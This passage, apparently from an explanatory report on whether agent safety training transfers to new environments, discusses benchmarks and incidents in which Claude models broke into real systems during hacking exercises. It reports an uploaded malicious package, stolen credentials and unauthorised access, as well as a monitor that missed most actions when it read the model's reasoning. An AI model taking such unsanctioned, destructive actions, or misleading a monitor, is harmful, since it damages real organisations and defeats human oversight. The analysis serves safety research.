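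The new tasks used the same two settings and the same 16 to 24 predicates per setting. If an agent receives a new tool, someone may have to write new predicates before the program can learn rules about it. The form of a rule also affects whether it covers unfamiliar commands. A rule based on the effect, such as "reads credentials and contacts an outside host", still applies whichever program sends the data, while a list of forbidden commands would miss an unfamiliar command with the same effect.

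*ToolHazard* (2026) uses a stricter split, with 60 environments for training and 28 others for testing. Its training data contain 1,040 examples in which an attacker has hidden instructions in the environment. The agent gains reward for completing the user's task and loses reward for obeying the attacker. This design can test whether resistance to hidden instructions carries over to new environments, but not whether an agent will recognise other kinds of harm there.

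### When a model misjudges whether its surroundings are real

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Each occurred during an exercise where the model's task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

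Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, but the model generally continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given single outputs without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise them as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

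Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was authorised. When researchers replayed the run with extra evidence, signs that the company was real made little difference, while signs that access was forbidden had a large effect:

| Evidence added | Share of replays in which the model engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
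| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure, though it did not find a single cause. This resembles the factory-floor critic's reliance on colour. If 99 per cent of a model's training environments were simulated, it might start by assuming a 1 per cent chance that a new environment is real. Evidence 20 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one would then raise that estimate to only about 17 per cent.

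Even that belief would not justify uploading malware, because a 17 per cent chance of harming real people is far too high. Li, Tang and Azizan's belief-based method would account for that chance, since it scores an action by its probability of staying safe given all the situations the agent might be in. Besides the misjudgement, the agent therefore made a second error by treating its belief that it was probably in a simulation as permission to act.

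A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can make the same misjudgement as the agent. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not. A safety critic for a language-model agent may therefore need to judge some evidence independently of the agent's account.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. Their lower rates are encouraging but don't measure how often the models would make the same mistake in a real environment.

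A separate incident occurred in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are improved training and awareness of being tested, and only improved training would be expected to help outside a test.

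### More varied training environments

Kim and colleagues found that varied demonstrations helped constraint learners separate real walls from spurious ones. If the same holds for language models, safety training in more varied environments should transfer better. Anthropic has some evidence for this. It developed environments in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

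Researchers later compared two versions of the model that had started from the same point midway through training. They scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios not used in training, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5 and 2.8 for a version trained with more of these environments. The comparison does not separate the effect of the environments' variety from that of their number. The final Mythos 5 had also trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which may account for part of the difference.

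### Local caution or broad knowledge

One reading of this evidence is that trained caution is limited to the kinds of environment used in training. *ClawSafety* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that safety in conversation does not fully transfer to agents. The poor ToolEmu scores of open-weight models support this hypothesis, as does the gap between seen and unseen tasks that Slutzky and colleagues measured with their customer-records agent. If this reading is right, developers have to train a language model, like SQRL's robot, for safety in every kind of environment it will enter.

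Broad pretraining may instead give language models the general knowledge of harm that small control agents lacked. Bonagiri and colleagues improved safety across 36 sets of tools with a few sentences, which no robot in the earlier experiments could have understood. *ClawSafety* cites the finding that training a model to write insecure code can cause misalignment in unrelated tasks as a sign that safety training may not transfer to agents. But the same finding shows that narrow training can broadly change a language model's behavior, although the change in this case was harmful.

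The Opus 4.7 incident suggests a way to reconcile the two readings. In replays of the attack, the model's reasoning included questions about ownership or authorisation only 1.5 per cent of the time. But when researchers asked who had authorised it to test a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had. The question may have prompted the answer, so this does not prove that the model had the relevant knowledge during the task, but it does suggest that the model had it and did not apply it. A robot's critic has no such knowledge of a hazard it has never encountered.

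Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model for safety with one set of tools and testing it with entirely different ones, with and without a general instruction to check who has authorised each action. If the instruction removed most of the violations, the model would mainly have needed a prompt to apply its earlier training. If violations stayed frequent, it would probably need training with the new tools as well.
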